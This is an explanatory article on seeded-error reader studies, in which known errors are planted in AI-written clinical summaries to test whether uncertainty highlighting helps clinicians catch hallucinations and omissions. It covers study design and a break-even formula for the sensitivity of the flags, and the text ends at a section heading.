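# Seeded-error reader studies of AI clinical summaries with uncertainty highlighting

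## What these studies test and why errors are planted

In a seeded-error reader study, researchers put known mistakes into AI-written summaries of patient records, then have clinicians check the summaries. Hospitals and clinics increasingly use software that summarizes a patient's notes, and some of these tools highlight the passages most likely to be wrong so that a clinician short of time can check those first. To find out whether the highlighting helps, researchers show some summaries with highlights and some without. They count the mistakes clinicians catch, time the reviews and ask how much the clinicians trusted the tool.

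### The summary and the signature

An AI clinical summary is a text that a large language model, a program trained to write fluently, composes from a longer record, such as ward notes, test results or the transcript of a consultation. The standard example is the discharge summary. As Imperial College London explains in *Could AI improve discharge summaries*, it informs the family doctor and the patient about diagnoses, test results, treatments and follow-up plans, which the writer has to gather from notes that different teams keep in different systems. April Liang, a hospital physician featured in Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026), estimates that this takes 15 to 30 minutes per patient. Liang and colleagues tried an AI tool on a 24-bed unit for ten weeks in 2025. Every morning, the unit's 11 physicians received an email with a draft summary for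 each of their patients, which they could edit or ignore.

AI tools also write clinical summaries other than discharge summaries. Ambient scribes draft a consultation note from the conversation between doctor and patient. Chart-review tools condense years of old notes for a doctor who is about to see the patient. Physicians assessed one such tool in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*.

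A draft note or discharge summary becomes part of the medical record when a clinician accepts it. Under the US rule on hospital records, *42 CFR 482.24*, the person responsible for a service must authenticate the entry about it. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* holds clinicians who use an AI scribe accountable for the accuracy of what enters the record and instructs them to check every output. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, written for the managers who buy these tools, lists missing and incorrect information among the hazards and says users should approve each output before anything further is done with it. The same condition applies to the NHS discharge-summary tool that EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* covered in April 2026.

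That check matters because NHS England permits an organisation to delete the recording and transcript once a clinician has signed off the scribe's summary as accurate, unless the organisation needs them to monitor the tool. After they are deleted, nobody can compare the summary with what the patient said.

So the case for the safety of these tools rests largely on the reviewing clinician. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, an audit of three commercial scribes, describe the usual reassurance in just those terms: a clinician signs every note. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, calls the clinician "the final filter", and adds that the arrangement presumes people review AI output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do. (In one experiment with AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, which PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly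 Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises, physicians on average missed two thirds of the faulty drafts.)

The main worry is what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. AHRQ links it to time pressure and heavy workload, and notes that hospitals adopt AI tools to reduce workload, but clinicians may check less carefully to get that benefit. A related tendency, automation complacency, is poor monitoring of a system that is nearly always right. Designers offer highlighting as a solution because it would let clinicians check less text while still checking the parts that most need it.

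### Hallucinations, omissions and flags

Summaries can have two basic kinds of error. A hallucination is a statement that the source record contradicts or does not support. An omission is important content in the source record that the summary leaves out.

Researchers define hallucinations differently. The study protocol *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* separates "factual errors", such as a wrong dose or wrong allergy information, from hallucinations, which it limits to content without support in the source documents. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, a system for flagging errors in medical summaries, use a wider definition that includes any unsupported statement. The wider definition is more practical for reader studies, since a dose that contradicts the record is also unsupported by it, and the clinician has to check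 the record either way.

Omissions are hard for clinicians to find because, as the review *For the record* notes, they must recognise what is absent instead of correcting what is present. Omissions are also hard to highlight because they leave no wrong sentence in the summary to mark. Bedi and colleagues address this by marking the source record as well as the summary. Red marks summary sentences that look unsupported, and blue marks source sentences that look important and seem to be missing from the summary.

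An uncertainty highlight, or flag, tells the reader that a passage may be wrong. The system scores each sentence or phrase and compares the score with a threshold. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the scores with a sentence stating that Marie Curie, a Polish physicist, won the Nobel Prize in 1901. (She won it in 1903.) On a scale where 1 means most uncertain, "Polish physicist" gets 0.08 and "1901" gets 0.81, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag only the year. Clinical systems can score how well the source record supports each sentence and flag the sentences with the lowest support. At any threshold, a system tends to miss some wrong sentences and flag some correct ones. A stricter threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct text. At the setting that Bedi and colleagues report in most detail, their system flagged 8 to 24 percent of summary sentences, depending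 on the type of document. Those flags covered 83 to 95 percent of the hallucinated sentences, leaving 5 to 17 percent unflagged.

### Why researchers plant the errors

In a reader study, clinicians (the readers) review a fixed set of cases under controlled conditions, and researchers compare their findings with an answer key, which a survey of opinion lacks. In the Imperial College London evaluation, 12 doctors judged discharge summaries from 1,294 hospital stays without knowing which ones a model had written. They approved 92 percent of the AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70 percent of those by clinicians. Approval rates are useful, but a doctor who overlooks a wrong dose will approve the summary that contains it, which raises the rate.

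Records of clinicians' edits have the same gap, because they show what a reviewer changed but not which errors the reviewer missed. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in a children's emergency department where clinicians edited 48 of 58 AI drafts but left most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations in place. To identify missed errors, someone must already know what was wrong with the drafts.

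Some researchers build the answer key from natural errors, the ones the AI made by itself. Bedi and colleagues had three clinicians carry out 75 reviews in which they looked for important content that the summaries had left out. Another language model, GPT-5, supplied the answer key, and two clinicians independently labelled 46 documents so that the researchers could test the model's labels. Natural errors are the mistakes that clinicians will meet in practice, but they make poor test material for several reasons that compound one another.

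Most sentences in a clinical summary are correct, and *Reverse Probing* (2026) describes the unsupported content as "sparse, scattered spans". Without planted errors, a clinician who spends an afternoon on a study may see only a handful of errors, too few to distinguish skill from luck.

Natural errors also differ from one summary to the next. One draft might have a trivial slip in a date, while another leaves out a blood thinner. If the highlighted summaries happen to contain the obvious errors and the plain summaries the subtle ones, the highlighting will look more effective than it is. A worse problem can arise within the highlighted summaries, because the system flags the natural errors that its scoring picks up easily, and people may find the same ones easy to spot. A higher catch rate for flagged natural errors could then be mostly due to how easy those errors are to spot, not to the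 flags.

The third problem is that finding natural errors is slow and the result is open to dispute. Fox and colleagues ran twelve automated searches over 565 notes and got 13,678 candidate errors, of which 5,898 passed an importance filter. Two AI models then tried to refute each one, with a third to break ties, and 618 survived. A physician who judged a blind sample upheld 20 of 21 survivors. The same physician also judged all nine rejected candidates in the sample to be genuine errors, and the models had rated all nine important before rejecting them. The count depended heavily on how strict the reviewing model was told to be. On a subset of 1,295 candidates, the same model confirmed 9.3 percent under a strict instruction and 79.0 percent under a lenient one.

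Human experts disagree too. The two clinicians who worked with Bedi and colleagues marked omissions in short visit notes, and their agreement was 0.72 on a scale where 1 means identical answers. In the Stanford University pilot, one physician rated a draft summary as likely to cause moderate harm because it did not mention that the patient had already finished a course of antibiotics, or that the later tablets were a precaution for an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers saw no risk in the same summary.

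Planting errors avoids most of these problems. The researchers know which sentence they altered and what it said before, so they can score readers on whether they caught the change. They can give every reader the same error. They can also show it flagged to one group and unflagged to another, which addresses the concern that flagged errors are simply easier to catch.

Fox and colleagues wrote 30 of their consultations themselves so that they could control the facts in that part of the material, and they included details that scribes tend to mishandle. A scribe may still record those details correctly, however. Altering the finished summary ensures that it contains the intended error.

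When researchers plant errors in a summary, the answer key covers only those errors. They still have to check the rest of the summary for errors they didn't plant, or a reader who finds one will seem to have raised a false alarm. The results are also useful only to the extent that the planted errors resemble the ones language models make.

### One summary, four kinds of passage

In an invented example, a 30-sentence discharge summary describes a 71-year-old woman admitted to hospital with pneumonia. She takes apixaban, an anticoagulant (a drug that slows blood clotting), because an irregular heartbeat puts her at risk of a stroke. Her source record gives the dose as 5 mg twice a day. The researchers change the dose in sentence 18 of the summary to 2.5 mg twice a day and flag the sentence. The record also documents a severe allergic reaction to penicillin, but the researchers change sentence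 6 to "No known drug allergies" and leave it unflagged. They also flag sentence 25, a correct request for the family doctor to repeat a kidney test in a week.

| | Flagged | Unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong** | Flagged error: the apixaban dose (sentence 18) | Unflagged error: the allergy statement (sentence 6) |
| **Correct** | False flag: the kidney test (sentence 25) | Correct unmarked text: the other 27 sentences |

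Two measures describe the highlighting and can be calculated before any clinician reads the summary. Flag sensitivity is the share of errors that are flagged, here one of two, or 50 percent. Flag precision is the share of flagged passages that are wrong, which is also one of two here.

Each kind of passage requires something different from the reader. The flag on the apixaban sentence warns of a problem but doesn't give the right answer, so the reader still has to find the dose in the record. The flag on the kidney test takes a minute or so to check, and a reader who meets many like it may start to ignore flags. The allergy sentence is the dangerous one because it looks exactly like the 27 correct sentences around it, and a reader will find the error only by checking unmarked text against the record. The lack of a flag means only that a score fell on one side of a threshold, but a hurried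 clinician may well take it to mean that the sentence is correct, which would be automation bias caused by trusting the highlighting too much, rather than the summary.

Highlighting may raise the total number of errors that clinicians catch, or it may only move their attention from unmarked text to marked text. Suppose a summary contains a wrong dose, which the highlighting flags, and a wrong allergy statement, which it doesn't. In the no-highlight arm, 100 readers see the summary without flags, and 50 catch each error. The detection rate, the share of errors that readers catch, is 100 out of 200. Another 100 readers see the flags, and 80 of them catch the dose. If 50 still catch the allergy statement, the total rises to 130 and the highlighting has helped. If only 20 do, the total is still 100, and the highlighting has only shifted detections from the allergy statement to the dose.

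If 35 readers caught the missing allergy, the total would be 115, a net gain, but 15 more readers than before would have sent the patient home with her penicillin allergy missing from the summary. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other, which a count of caught errors doesn't measure. A study that planted only the wrong dose would report the same rise, from 50 to 80, in all three cases.

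## What makes a planted error a fair test

It is fair to count a missed planted error against the reader or the highlighting only if the error meets four conditions. The reader must be able to check it against the source record. It should read like something the summarizing model would write, and it should matter for the patient's care. It also needs one correct answer, so that two people with the record would make the same correction.

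In the invented discharge summary, the researchers changed the apixaban dose from 5 mg to 2.5 mg twice a day. Doctors prescribe both doses, so the mistake is believable, and too low a dose leaves the patient at higher risk of a stroke. But if a pharmacist's note from the patient's fourth day in hospital lowers the dose to 2.5 mg, the altered sentence is true, and the study would penalise every reader who checked it properly and left it alone.

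Researchers sometimes plant "errors" that are not errors. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, had a language model add an unconfirmed diagnosis to hospital notes, worded as a possibility, to see whether other models would repeat it. They used diagnostic codes to choose conditions that the record did not support. A clinician on the team reviewed 24 of the insertions and found that only 14 were genuine errors, so a reader with perfect judgement would have scored 58 percent on that set.

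The answer key also has to specify where each planted error begins and ends. In *Mycelium*, a study of hallucination benchmarks, Belikova and Rykov (2026) compared the passages that different people had marked as hallucinated in the same texts. In 22 percent of the pairs that differed, one person's markings lay inside the other's. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance whether a reader who circles the whole sentence, or only the wrong number in it, has caught the error.

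### From real mistakes to planted ones

Planted errors should be based on mistakes the model really makes. To find these, researchers run the tool on a set of records, have clinicians search the output for errors, and sort the errors by type. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) describes a similar process with two commercial scribes. Medical residents acted out 11 consultations from scripts based on real ones, then found 127 errors in the 44 draft notes. Reviewers classed 69 percent of these as omissions and 15 percent as irrelevant or misplaced text. Additions and wrong outputs, such as a contrast dye linked to the wrong test, made up 8 percent each. Omissions were 83 percent of one product's errors and 54 percent of the other's, so researchers should copy the mix of error types from the tool they are testing.

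The mix of error types also varies between audits. Omissions account for 23 percent of errors in the audit of scribes by Fox and colleagues, but 54 to 86 percent in other published audits. Fox and colleagues think differences in method alone could produce such a gap.

Sampling also finds errors that few people would invent. In one consultation in that audit, the clinician explicitly took back a treatment, but two products recorded it as given. In a companion paper on omissions, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report that two of the three scribes documented physical examinations for telephone consultations. To copy that pattern, researchers could add a normal chest examination to a correct summary of a telephone consultation.

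Researchers need a correct summary before they can plant an error in it, and correct summaries are hard to find. When Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the same consultations, every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. After the team repaired the notes, 17 still failed the strictest check.

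The alteration should change as little as possible while keeping the summary consistent with itself. In the invented summary, the researchers replaced the penicillin allergy with "No known drug allergies". If a later sentence says the patient got doxycycline because of her penicillin allergy, a reader can spot the contradiction without opening the source record. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted errors in the logs of AI agents that order drugs and tests, and updated the final answer whenever it mentioned a value that the error had changed. Ghafouri also made 60 harmless edits, such as an extra zero after a decimal point, to check that the models judging the logs were reacting to the error and not to the editing. Liu and colleagues instead controlled for editing traces by having their model first rephrase a passage neutrally, to make the control version,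 and then add the diagnosis to the rephrased passage, so the two versions differed only in the error.

Clinicians who did not write the errors should then confirm each one against the source record and grade its severity. Someone also has to search the rest of the text again for natural errors. A few summaries without planted errors help check that search, because reviewers should find almost nothing in them.

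### Rules for a language model that inserts errors

Writing and checking dozens of errors by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use a language model to insert them. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, set unusually strict rules for this. They were testing automatic scoring of AI answers to medical questions, but the procedure would work for summaries too. Two models first judge independently whether a type of error fits the text, since a dosage error needs a dose, and both must agree before it is used. Another model inserts a single error and lists its changes. A program then checks that the listed changes account for every difference from the original. A final model check confirms that the intended error is present, that it could plausibly affect diagnosis or management, and that the text is still fluent. If an attempt fails, the researchers retry it once with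 the feedback attached, and discard it if it fails again.

In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 inserted exactly one, two or three errors of a set type into a radiology report, then judged whether the change was plausible for that kind of scan and part of the body. If it wasn't, the model could try up to five more times. An expert who read 100 of the altered reports still found 6 implausible. At that rate, a reader study with 30 planted errors would include about two that readers might catch just because they look odd.

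These rules cannot remove the tendencies of the model that inserts the errors. When Liu and colleagues used a different model to write the false diagnoses, their main test model repeated 10 percent of those related to the patient's main illness, down from 25 percent, and 8 percent of unrelated ones, down from 16 percent. The second model's insertions were much shorter, and insertions of similar length had similar effects. Human readers might well respond to length too. If one model both plants the errors and powers the highlighting, the highlighting may work better on those errors than on the ones that occur in a hospital.

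Errors written by hand have a different bias, towards what the writer thinks of. A clinician asked for dangerous mistakes will probably think of a tenfold overdose before a treatment that someone proposed and then withdrew. Fox and colleagues found that the published classifications of scribe errors had no category for the withdrawn treatment. But errors that physicians curate may be harder to catch. The same AI judge, tested on telling faulty texts from correct ones, scored 0.83 when physicians had curated the errors and 0.94 when Fox and colleagues had constructed them, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The comparison is loose, because the physicians' texts came without a source record.

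Natural errors left in place are realistic by definition, but the answer key can include only those that somebody found, so the set is skewed towards errors that are easy to find. Belikova and Rykov also describe semi-natural errors, which researchers provoke by arranging the conditions under which the model writes. For example, Fox and colleagues scripted consultations around details that scribes mishandle. The model makes these errors itself, but researchers can't make it produce a particular one.

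Results from constructed texts can transfer poorly to natural ones. Fox and colleagues used a model to detect omissions in constructed notes and in 261 real scribe notes. It flagged 37 percent of the constructed notes with an omission and 6 percent of the clean ones. On the real notes, the figures were 85 and 44 percent, because omissions occur throughout real notes rather than in one planned place. Flag precision measured on carefully cleaned summaries may therefore be too high. The best compromise is probably to use planted errors for the main comparison, add a smaller set of confirmed natural errors, and report the two sets of results separately.

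### Severity is for blinded clinicians to decide

The clearest warning about severity comes from radiology. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) tested software that scores AI-written scan reports, using 300 altered versions of 100 real reports. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote three versions of each report and planted between zero and seven errors in each version. The researchers planned errors in nine categories and matched them to each report's content, so a false comparison with an earlier scan, for instance, appeared only where the original mentioned one. Every planned error was supposed to be clinically significant, meaning that it would change the patient's management or follow-up. The model inserted 1,072 of the 1,075 planned errors.

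Four radiologists, who did not know what the model had planted, then compared the reports with the originals, with two radiologists reading each report. They logged 1,582 errors and rated only 29 percent of them significant. Among hallucinations, the most common type, they rated 71 percent insignificant. Natural errors can't explain much of this, because the radiologists found only three errors in 32 readings of reports with nothing planted. Corbière and colleagues' explanation is that an added finding is often benign. For example, a report of a small kidney cyst is false if the scan showed none, but nobody would treat such a cyst.

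Two readings of the 1,072 planted errors gave the radiologists 2,144 chances to log one. They logged about 460 significant errors, so they noticed an error and considered it important in only about a fifth of those chances. If a study using errors like these reported that readers missed 40 percent of the "clinically significant" ones, those readers might have sensibly ignored trivial errors.

Farrow and colleagues' result looks much better. Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, assessed 117 of their planted errors, with two reviewers for each. In 80 percent of the verdicts, the reviewer said the error would change diagnosis or management. It probably helped that the model that checked the errors had screened for this. But the two reviewers agreed on only 69 percent of the errors, and two people who each said yes at random 80 percent of the time would agree on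 68 percent. So although the reviewers may have shared the view that most of the errors mattered, they hardly agreed on which ones.

The radiologists also agreed less on severity than on the errors themselves. Their agreement was 0.69 for the total number of errors and 0.40 for the number of significant ones, where 1 means that two radiologists ranked the reports identically.

A written guide helps graders agree on how important a clinical fact is. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade facts without one, the models' agreement was 0.18, barely above chance. With a guide, and a different pair of models, it was 0.66. Two clinicians who later used the guide on separate samples gave the same grade as the models in 25 of 32 cases, and were never more than one grade away. Graders also need context. In a quick, blind review of ten missing facts that the software had graded critical, a physician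 agreed that one was critical. After going back over the cases and considering context left out of the quick review, the physician agreed on six, though this second review was no longer blind.

To support a claim about severity, at least two clinicians should grade each error with the source record open and without knowing the intended grade. Researchers should publish how often the graders agreed and report detection separately for the errors that all the graders called serious. Severity rules set in advance are consistent, but they may not have been checked by clinicians. Ghafouri's rules, for example, put a tenfold overdose in the highest of four harm levels, but no clinician had reviewed those levels.

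### Omissions are the hard case

Before researchers can plant an omission, they have to define what belongs in a summary. In *OmitEHR*, a tool that looks for omissions, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) count a sentence in the source record as omitted if it is salient, meaning that a clinician would include its content, and the summary does not cover it. To estimate salience, they trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences clinicians had carried over into their own summaries. Doctors can disagree even about coverage. Two who judged whether summaries reflected the content of 300 source sentences agreed at only 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement.

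Like the system by Bedi and colleagues, OmitEHR points to the source record, because an omission leaves no text in the summary to highlight. It picks out the 100 most salient sentences in the record, has a language model check each against the summary, and lists those that the summary doesn't cover. Two clinicians reviewed the top ten candidates for each of 25 summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten, and the rest were false flags. In a reader study, an omission counts as flagged if the tool marks the matching source sentence, but a reader who never looks at the source record won't see the mark. The marks' position on the screen could therefore affect the result as much as their accuracy.

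Biro points out that when nothing marks a missing fact, a doctor checking a scribe's note has to remember the consultation to notice it, which gets harder after several more patients. Readers in a study never met the patient and can only search the source record. A study may therefore underestimate how well doctors notice omissions when they check a note minutes after the visit, and it gives little evidence of how quickly their memory fades. Omissions may not be harder to notice than other errors, since physicians in an experiment with AI-drafted replies to patients caught both at about the same rate.

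Removing a fact is also difficult because clinical notes repeat information. Fox and colleagues found that 32 percent of the facts in their notes appeared in more than one place. Of their 126 attempts to remove all trace of a fact, 44 percent failed their checks, mostly because the fact was still somewhere in the note or because the note no longer read naturally.

Suppose researchers delete the penicillin allergy from the allergy section of a summary, but the account of the hospital stay still says the patient got doxycycline because of it. A reader who reports nothing may have missed the gap, or may have read the later sentence and decided that the summary was good enough. A doctor who checks only the allergy section before prescribing could still harm the patient. In the notes that Fox and colleagues altered, a surviving full restatement of the fact was usually under a different heading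 (55 of 61 cases). Their best detector flagged 53 percent of notes in which no trace of the fact remained but only 7 percent of those with a full restatement.

Researchers can plant both complete and partial omissions, mapping every mention of a fact before removing any and scoring the two types separately. Planting only complete omissions would make scoring easier, but Fox and colleagues warn that these are unrepresentative of omissions in general. For partial omissions, the instructions must tell readers whether information in the wrong section counts as missing.

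### Three hard examples

Whether a planted error is fair can depend on the patient's record. Wrongly expanded abbreviations are realistic, since the AI drafts in the trial that Yesil reports contained them. Suppose the record of a man with a heart murmur lists "MS" among his diagnoses, and the summary expands it to "multiple sclerosis". If the record includes a heart ultrasound that shows mitral stenosis, a narrowed valve, the reader can prove the expansion wrong and correct it. If nothing else in the record shows what "MS" stands for, the reader can only query it, so researchers should leave that version out.

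An outdated medication is a harder case because listing it was once correct. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) lists wrong dates and wrongly ordered events among the main types of error in real AI summaries. Suppose the admission note lists lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, and the doctors stop it on the third day because the patient's kidneys are failing. A summary that lists lisinopril as a current medication is wrong, even though a sentence in the record supports it. The definition of a hallucination therefore has to refer to the record as it stood when the model wrote the summary. The error is fair if the record has a dated order to stop the drug and the summary presents the drug as current. A summary that said "admitted on lisinopril" would be correct. Highlighting based on whether any sentence in the record supports a claim could easily leave this error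 unflagged, so the error is a good candidate for testing whether readers still check unmarked text.

The third example is a hedge that becomes a firm diagnosis. A doctor writes "possible pulmonary embolism" (a blood clot in the lung) and orders a scan, but the summary lists the embolism as a diagnosis. That is an error unless a later result confirms the clot, so the researchers have to read to the end of the record before they plant it. People make this mistake too. In one clinician-written note that Fox and colleagues checked, "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis. Recording a bruise as definite does no harm, but doing the same with a lung clot could put a patient on anticoagulants for months, so clinicians have to grade the harm from each error, not just from each type.

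Hedges are also open to interpretation. Liu and colleagues give the example of a patient who keeps asking whether a cancer has come back, so the doctor writes that it is unlikely even though no one suspects it. The radiologists in the study by Corbière and colleagues agreed less about errors of certainty (0.59) than about invented findings (0.82). A change from "possible" to a definite diagnosis is clear enough to plant, unlike a change from "probable" to "likely".

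## Comparing flagged errors, unflagged errors and summaries without highlights

Researchers need a no-highlight arm to tell whether highlighting helps readers catch errors. Suppose readers of highlighted summaries catch 80 percent of the flagged errors and 20 percent of the unflagged ones. If they would have caught 20 percent of both kinds without highlights, the flags helped a lot and did no harm. If they would have caught 80 percent of both, the flags added nothing and made them miss most of the errors in unmarked text. The 60-point gap is the same in both cases.

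The baseline is how often readers catch an error in a summary without highlights. The gain from highlighting is the increase over that rate when the same error is flagged, and the loss is the decrease when the summary has highlights but the error is not flagged.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports this three-way comparison for software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions. In the experiment, 120 medical students each prescribed drugs for nine invented patients, and every patient's list included one drug unsafe for that patient. For three patients the software warned about the unsafe drug, for three it warned about a safe drug instead, and for three the students knew it was switched off. The researchers randomly assigned the patients to these conditions.

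The students caught 92 percent of the errors that the software warned about, 22 percent of those it missed, and 51 percent of errors when it was off. The 70-point gap between the first two figures therefore combines a 41-point gain and a 29-point loss, both measured against having the software off. The loss may be partly due to false warnings, because the software gave one every time it missed an error.

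Many experiments lack a condition without highlights. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023), volunteers without medical training searched mammograms (breast X-rays) on which red boxes marked suspicious areas. The volunteers missed more cancers outside the boxes than inside them. Kunar and Watson note that they could not compare these results with searching without the detection system, because the volunteers used it throughout.

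### The break-even point

Let s be the flag sensitivity. Let d_f be the detection rate for flagged errors, d_u the rate for unflagged errors, and d_0 the rate in the no-highlight arm. With highlights on, readers catch a share s·d_f of all errors because of flagged ones and (1 − s)·d_u because of unflagged ones. Highlighting raises the total when

s·d_f + (1 − s)·d_u > d_0

Subtracting d_u from both sides gives s·(d_f − d_u) > d_0 − d_u. If readers catch flagged errors more often than unflagged ones, dividing by d_f − d_u gives

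s > (d_0 − d_u) / (d_f − d_u)

The right-hand side is the break-even sensitivity, which equals the loss on an unflagged error divided by the sum of that loss and the gain on a flagged error.

For example, suppose readers catch 80 percent of flagged errors (d_f = 0.8), 20 percent of unflagged errors (d_u = 0.2) and 40 percent of errors in summaries without highlights (d_0 = 0.4). The break-even sensitivity is 0.2 / 0.6, or one third. If the tool flags 70 percent of errors, readers catch 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62 percent of them, compared with 40 percent without highlights. If it flags only 30 percent, they catch 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38 percent, slightly fewer than without highlights. Using the figures from Lyell and colleagues, the break-even sensitivity is 41 percent.

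In this formula, d_f has to count what the readers catch, not what the tool marks. When Bedi and colleagues tried their system with three clinicians, one of their measures counted an omission as covered if the clinician highlighted it or the system flagged it, which makes d_f 100 percent by definition. The clinicians independently highlighted only 52 percent of the flagged sentences, although some of the others may have been false flags. Bedi and colleagues reported the clinicians' own finds separately, and that is the correct figure for the formula.

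The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, set out to put data from a UK breast-screening trial into probability models like those used in reliability engineering. In a handbook chapter on the same subject, *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues stress that designers have to weigh gains for some patients against damage to others. Weighting each error by the harm it could do makes that possible, and s becomes the flagged share of the total weight instead of the errors.

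Suppose a tool flags seven minor errors, each with a weight of 1, and misses three serious ones, each with a weight of 5. It flags 70 percent of the errors but only 32 percent of the weight (7/22), just below the break-even point of one third. If severity does not affect detection rates, readers catch 62 percent of the errors with highlighting, up from 40 percent without it, but the share they catch by weight falls from 40 to 39 percent. Clinicians often disagree about severity, so reporting the weight at which the conclusion changes also helps. In this example, highlighting does net harm if a serious error counts for more than about 4.7 minor ones.

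The detection rates may change with the tool. Clinicians who learn that the highlighting rarely misses an error have less reason to check unmarked text, so d_u may fall as s rises. Lowering the threshold for a flag raises s but also adds false flags, and readers may then check each flag less carefully. If a lower threshold raises s from 70 to 90 percent, but d_f falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and d_u from 0.2 to 0.1, readers would catch 55 percent of the errors instead of 62.

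Readers can also react to a poor tool by checking more. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), professional translators corrected machine translations in which likely errors were highlighted. Some said that after the highlights missed errors, they ignored the highlights and checked every sentence. A break-even point from one study therefore applies only to tools with similar sensitivity and precision. Researchers have to test at least two settings of the tool to find out how the break-even point changes.

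### Real flags and assigned flags

Researchers can choose which errors to flag or let a real detector choose. With a real detector, readers see the flags they would see at work, but the errors it misses may also be harder for people to find.

Sarti and colleagues found evidence of this overlap. They compared the highlights from two automatic detectors with the edits of translators who had seen no highlights. The translators were 1.8 to 3.5 times as likely to edit text that a detector would have highlighted as other text. With randomly placed highlights, the ratio was 1.1 to 1.2. So the detectors were largely marking text that people were inclined to change anyway.

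In an invented example of how this can mislead, researchers plant 30 errors and a detector flags 20 of them. The table gives the average number of errors a reader catches.

| | No highlights | Highlights |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 errors that the detector flags | 10 | 16 |
| The 10 errors that the detector misses | 2 | 2 |
| All 30 errors | 12 | 18 |

Readers catch 20 percent of the ten unflagged errors with or without highlights, so highlighting causes no loss on those errors. Comparing that figure with the 40 percent of all errors that readers catch without highlights would wrongly suggest a 20-point loss, because the errors the detector missed were the hard ones. The overall comparison, 18 errors caught with highlights against 12 without, is still correct for this tool. But the break-even formula would give one third, even though no unflagged error became harder to catch. Researchers who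 use a real detector should therefore split the no-highlight arm's results into errors the detector would have flagged and errors it would have missed.

A good detector also leaves few unflagged errors to study. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026), 12 people answered questions about fictional company documents with the help of AI-written answers. The researchers planted errors in some of the AI answers, and GPT-5 flagged all 104 sentences that contained them, along with 19 correct sentences. The experiment could therefore measure the gain from highlighting flagged errors but not any loss on unflagged ones. Even at the flag sensitivity that Bedi and colleagues reported for hallucinations, a study with 30 planted errors would have only about two to five unflagged ones.

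Planted errors may also be unusually easy for some detectors to find. Sarti and colleagues planted 13 critical errors, such as a reversed number or an added "not", before they ran their detectors. Only the method based on the translation model's own uncertainty highlighted all 13 in both languages, probably because the model would not have chosen the planted words itself, whereas it does choose the words in its natural errors. Zhang and colleagues trained their detector to predict how often a claim is unsupported when the model answers the same question many times. An error that the model makes every time could therefore get a low uncertainty score and no flag. A study that measures flag sensitivity only on planted errors may overestimate it for the errors that occur in a hospital.

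When researchers assign the flags themselves, they can rotate them across groups of readers, so that the same error is compared when flagged, when unflagged and in a summary without highlights. Three groups are enough for the two planted errors in the invented discharge summary.

| | Apixaban dose | Penicillin allergy |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | Flagged | Unflagged |
| Group B | Unflagged | Flagged |
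| Group C | No highlights | No highlights |

Rotation also works at other sensitivities. With ten errors and a target sensitivity of 70 percent, the researchers can make ten versions of the highlighting, each flagging a different set of seven errors, so that every error is flagged in seven of the ten versions. Groups A and B then have the same mix of easy and hard errors among their flagged and unflagged ones, so any difference in detection comes from the flags.

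If each reader works both with and without highlights, the researchers have to rotate the summaries between conditions, because nobody can check the same summary afresh twice. Kamei and colleagues compared four displays, one of them without highlights, using four sets of 20 texts. Each reader used a different set with each display, and across readers every set appeared with every display. The order of conditions also matters, because readers may improve with practice or get tired. Lyell and colleagues randomised whether students did the scenarios without software first or last.

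Randomly assigned flags may not resemble those of any real tool. A random draw could leave a tenfold overdose unmarked while flagging a subtle change in wording that no tool would detect. A reader who spots the overdose may stop trusting the highlighting and check everything, which would raise d_u above its value in a hospital.

A study can use both methods by giving one group the detector's real flags, another group the same number of rotated flags, and a third group no highlights. Comparing the real flags with no highlights shows this tool's overall effect. The rotated flags show what happens when easier errors go unflagged, which matters because the next version of the tool may miss different errors. In the invented example with 30 errors, readers without highlights caught only two of the ten that the detector missed, so highlighting could reduce detection of those errors only slightly.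 They caught half of the other 20, so detection could fall much more if those errors went unflagged.

A cheaper version needs only two groups. The researchers keep most of the detector's flags but remove a few at random for each reader, so that errors the detector can find sometimes appear unflagged. This lowers the detector's sensitivity as readers experience it, so the researchers should remove only a small share of the flags.

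### False flags

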